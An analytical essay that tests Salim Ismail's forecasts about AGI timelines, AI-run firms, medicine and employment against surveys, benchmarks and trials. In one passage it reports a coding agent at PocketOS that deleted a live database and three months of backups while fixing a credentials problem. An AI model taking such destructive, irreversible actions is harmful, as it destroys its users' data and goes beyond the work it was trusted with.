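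Kurzweil's date is 18 years earlier than the superforecasters' median and 21 years earlier than the experts', but the forecasts are for very different milestones. The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation where AI fell short would delay that date, so Kurzweil's human-level AI could arrive well before it.

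The institute also asked people to assume that the milestone would come this century, which makes the medians earlier than they would otherwise be. If an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that it will come this century, a median of 2050 implies only a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it will come by 2050.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20%. They were answering the same question, so the gap does not come from different definitions. They still agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case, since a one-in-five chance of such an upheaval within about two years is already serious.

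### How good have the forecasts been?

Most people have underestimated AI progress. In October, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

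An older set of forecasts moved in the same direction. In the February 2024 episode, Diamandis and Ismail discussed a chart from the investment firm ARK Invest showing how far away forecasters thought AGI was. The estimate was 50 years in 2020, 34 in 2021, 18 in 2022 and 8 in 2023. The expected date thus moved from 2070 to 2031 in three years, while Kurzweil kept to his forecast of 2029.

This is a good reason to suspect that the medians of 2047 and 2050 are too late, particularly as the institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. It is weaker evidence for any particular earlier date. Todd's forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so unexpectedly fast progress in that period could explain many of the misses. Test scores and revenue may also rise long before AI can do the hardest parts of every profession. Experts' timelines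 sometimes lengthen, too. Wiblin recorded a video about why many had lengthened over the previous year, though by the time he published it, the experts were already changing their minds again.

Ismail can't be scored this way because he hasn't given a date. He said in January that most of these things are easier to identify and label afterward. But the executives he advises have to hire staff and choose products before then, and it would help them more to know when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work than whether it counts as general.

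## How do his forecasts for companies and work compare with the evidence?

Ismail takes his view of companies from the British economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market has a cost. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract, while a manager can tell an employee what to do. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying it outside.

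In a draft of his next book, Ismail argues that AI agents are driving the cost of searching, negotiating, monitoring and deciding towards zero. He says managers who mainly pass information up and down then lose their purpose, and the company survives as an "accountability shell", a legal entity responsible for what its agents do. People set its aims, judge difficult cases and take responsibility for the results.

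Coase's theory alone does not imply the end of the traditional firm. A firm's size depends on how the cost of organising work inside compares with the cost of buying it outside, and AI lowers both. If both fall by 90%, whichever option was cheaper remains cheaper. Coase noted that the telephone and telegraph tended to make firms larger by making it cheaper to manage people at a distance.

*Will AI Kill the Firm* (Mahroum, 2025) describes further reasons why firms exist, which the economist Oliver Williamson gave in 1975. People cannot foresee everything when they sign a contract, and they sometimes take advantage of each other, which does most harm when an investment is highly specialised. Mahroum thinks AI can now design reliable agreements that software enforces automatically. But software can only enforce the terms it contains, so it would not cover the unforeseen events that worried Williamson.

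Ismail has a better case about hierarchy inside the firm. He cites Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University, who studied when people must coordinate to get a correct result. They must do so when new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, as when two teams spend from one budget, but not when it only adds to earlier conclusions, as when several offices each count their own sales. By Ju's count, coordination was unnecessary for 74% of 65 business workflows but only 42% of 13,417 occupational tasks. Ju also warned that coordination can improve the quality of work even where correctness doesn't require it.

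Ismail accepts that agents also bring new costs, because somebody has to check their work. He describes a coding agent that tried to fix a credentials problem at PocketOS in April 2026 and deleted the company's live database and three months of backups in nine seconds. A writer for the business school IMD starts from the same theory and reaches a milder conclusion, that AI will remake firms and jobs but eliminate neither.

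### What he has forecast

Ismail's forecasts come from a March 2026 summary by OpenExO, his April interview with Info-Tech Research Group and the book draft from about May. He repeated the 2036 forecast in his August slides, where he describes the future firm as "100x more performant".

| Forecast | Made | Due | Checkable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates 80–90% of standardized work | March | No date | No, "standardized" has no definition |
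| Software valuations and middle-management hiring fall; individuals outperform teams | March | Now | Yes |
| A typical company needs 20–30% of its former staff | April | No date | No |
| AI's share of a firm's workforce rises about 10 points every 10 months | May | From early 2027 | No |
| Most firms go through a turbulent transition, paying for old and new systems at once | May | 2026 to about 2031 | Partly |
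| Separate AI-run units beat AI that vendors add to existing firms | May | 2028 | No |
| Firms have 50 people where they had 500 in 2024, and produce ten times as much | May | 2036 | No |

The signs he said to watch for now are weak evidence. Software shares had already dropped sharply by mid-February, according to *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), a *Moonshots* episode, so OpenExO was describing a fall that had begun. Share prices also reflect what investors expect rather than what has happened. Ismail reports that American public companies cut their number of managers by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025, but the cuts came before the open-source agents of late 2025 that he says triggered the change. As an example of an individual outperforming a team, he cites Peter Steinberger, who built the first version of the agent software OpenClaw in one evening, but one case doesn't show how often this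 happens.

Ismail expects a firm to pay for both its old and new systems during the transition, so the new one becomes cheaper only after 18 to 30 months. A firm that started in March 2026 would reach that point between September 2027 and September 2028, so poor results today are compatible with either success or failure. He cites a survey in which only 27% of executives said AI had met their expectations for return on investment. Adoption can be slow even when a client is convinced. In the February episode, he described a large European company that called his proposal fantastic, then put it on the agenda for a planning meeting in October.

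Some of Ismail's numbers conflict. He puts AI's share of the workforce in software, marketing and consulting at about 70%. If that share rose ten points every ten months, it would reach 100% by the end of 2028, but the firm he forecasts for 2036 still employs 50 people.

The 2036 forecast implies a hundredfold rise in output per person over 12 years, or 47% a year. Ismail's historical precedent is the electrification of factories, which he says raised productivity by 5.4% a year in the 1920s. At that rate, output per person would not quite double in 12 years. His detailed examples for 2036 are less extreme than the hundredfold forecast. In one, a manufacturer makes four times as much with 3,200 people instead of 28,000, a 35-fold gain per person. In another, a government licensing agency cuts its staff by 73% but its budget by only a third.

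Some businesses expect staff cuts to be smaller still. According to Bain's *the future of opex in the agent economy*, many technology leaders picture staff still accounting for 70 to 80% of operating costs, with AI use making up the rest. Bain doesn't expect even that shift to go smoothly.

### Can AI do the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is one of the most direct tests of whether AI can replace paid workers. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025.

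In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress on complete pieces of work, and it supports Ismail's view that companies should prepare early. But the scores are still well below what his staffing forecast requires.

Suppose an agent attempts every project, a person checks each result, and people redo the failures from scratch. If p is the success rate and c is the time spent checking, as a share of the time the project would take a person, then the human labour that remains is

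c + (1 − p)

If AI succeeds on 41.3% of projects and checking its work takes 10% of the original labour, companies would still need 69% of that labour. Reducing this to 20 to 30% would require a success rate of 80 to 90%. The calculation may slightly overstate the labour needed, since a failed attempt may still save someone time. But the index excludes projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, which are a large part of most office jobs.

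Epoch AI set a higher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so they did much of each task well. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

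Both tests suggest that AI will replace outside contractors on well-defined projects before it replaces employees. The models in Epoch's test also relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a problem for Ismail's plan to have agents supervise other agents.

In one of his main corporate examples, Ismail writes that the payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service workers with AI. The outcome was more mixed than he suggests. Klarna's chief executive said in 2025 that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for the work again.

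### Should doctors stop diagnosing?

Ismail's boldest example of people stepping back from a task is medicine. He told Info-Tech that doctors make the right diagnosis 74% of the time, doctors with AI 76%, and AI alone 88%. He concluded that doctors "should not be doing any diagnosis of any kind" and should spend the time on treatment and their patients.

The first two figures match a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors used OpenAI's GPT-4 and half used their usual reference sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, slightly higher than Ismail's figure.

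But these scores measured the quality of reasoning. Doctors earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, weighing the evidence for and against each, and choosing the next steps, so a score of 74% doesn't mean they got a quarter of their diagnoses wrong. The researchers also gave GPT-4 a case summary that already contained the patient's history, examination and test results, which somebody has to gather in a clinic.

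*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) found that AI models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of written cases. Members of the British public who described the same cases to the models in their own words identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of them, no better than people without the models.

Doctors can also learn to use AI better than the first trial suggests. In a 2025 trial of 92 doctors by Goh and colleagues, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on decisions about patient care than those without it, and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. A larger Swedish trial of breast screening, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, included about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more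 false alarms. In interim results, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Ismail is right that AI can free up doctors' time, but the radiologists in this trial still made diagnoses.

### Do agents already improve themselves?

In its March summary, OpenExO said that agents "improve themselves continuously" and that this would give the firms using them an unbridgeable lead. It called this recursive self-improvement, a term that usually means AI building better AI. By May, Ismail had narrowed the claim to agents that refine their own prompts, training data and working methods. In his invoice-processing example, the system adjusts some settings itself and proposes other changes for people to approve.

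The March claim was premature as a description of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and it thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. This is stronger evidence because METR is independent and saw internal data. So AI was speeding up its own development by late 2026, although people were still leading most of the work.

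AI progress can speed up without turning into an explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each gain in AI leads to a further gain r times as large. The gains never die out if r is 1 or more, but if r is below 1 they shrink each round and add up to 1/(1 − r) times the original. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which adds only 11 to 25% to the original gain.

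Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find and that each step takes far more resources than the last. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress at its present speed. He admits he could be wrong.

The best reply is that the loop may get stronger as people do less of the research. If AI did a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast when f is 26% and ten times when it is 90%, so most of the gain comes as AI takes over the last of the work. In September, six weeks before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Naam also wrote that he saw no sign of acceleration. One company's speed-up on well-specified tasks doesn't refute him, but it weakens that part of his case.

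Ismail's argument about companies doesn't depend on who is right. An invoice system that makes fewer mistakes each month is valuable even if it never helps design a better model. But he still needs evidence that such gains compound until competitors can't catch up, and the draft doesn't provide any.

### Will there be more jobs?

If companies need only 20 to 30% of their staff, Ismail expects people to create five times as many companies. At 20%, this would just preserve the present number of jobs. If each company produced as much as one does today, customers would also have to buy five times as much. On his 2036 figures, keeping everyone employed would take ten times as many companies, each producing ten times as much as today, so total output would have to rise a hundredfold.

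Ismail supports his optimism with two examples he has used since at least Moonshots' *How AI Will Change Business Forever With Salim Ismail* (2023). One is the cash machine. In his version, it made a bank branch ten times cheaper to run, banks opened ten times as many branches, and the number of tellers didn't change.

The economist James Bessen, whose research made the story famous, found much smaller changes. The average American urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together these changes would have left about 7% fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the growth in branches did make up for most of the loss. Looser rules on where banks could open branches also contributed to that growth. The number of tellers in the United States later fell from around 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 by 2023, as customers moved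 to banking online and by phone. Cash machines had taken over part of the teller's job, but phones removed much of the need to visit a branch.

As his other example, Ismail says that South Korea, Sweden and Germany have the most robots and the lowest unemployment. South Korea ranked first in 2023, with 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to the International Federation of Robotics. It was followed by Singapore, China and Germany, with Sweden sixth. In 2024 unemployment was under 3% in South Korea and about 3.4% in Germany, but 8.4% in Sweden, among the highest rates in the European Union.

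Studies of how robots affect employment have reached different conclusions. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas that adopted them most. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that German manufacturing lost jobs to robots while services gained about as many. Ismail's claim that automation has created more work "100 times out of 100" is therefore too strong, although earlier waves of automation haven't led to mass unemployment.

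So far, AI's effects are clearest among people starting their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was responsible for the drop in youth hiring, which had also occurred in jobs with little exposure. Ismail expects a drop until new work appears, but these studies can't yet show whether it will be temporary.

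His draft is much gloomier than his interview. He writes that a marketing department of 40 might need only eight people, and that the hardest problem will be the middle 60% of workers, who are good at the coordination that AI takes over. He warns that companies that stop hiring juniors will run out of experienced staff within a decade. He also cites modelling by David Shrier of Imperial College London that projects a shortfall of 155 million jobs over ten years across the United States and the European members of the OECD, more than a third of the jobs there now. Shrier's method counts jobs that economic growth would normally have created but didn't, so the figure depends on the past relationship between growth and employment. Even so, the projection is hard to reconcile with Ismail's assurance that new companies will replace the lost work.

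In Metatrends' *The Organizational Singularity Is Here*, Diamandis quotes Ismail's advice to build a company instead of getting a job. He also supports a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which suggests that he doesn't expect new businesses to provide for everybody.

Ismail hedges his forecasts. He told Info-Tech that the world faces about ten years of serious danger before it can reach abundance, and that he might be wrong about jobs because he wears "rose colored glasses". In the draft he says his forecasts will "inevitably be wrong in specific numbers" but right about the direction. By that standard, a firm that shrank from 500 people to 400 by 2036 would support his forecast, though its managers would have needed a very different plan if it had shrunk to 50.
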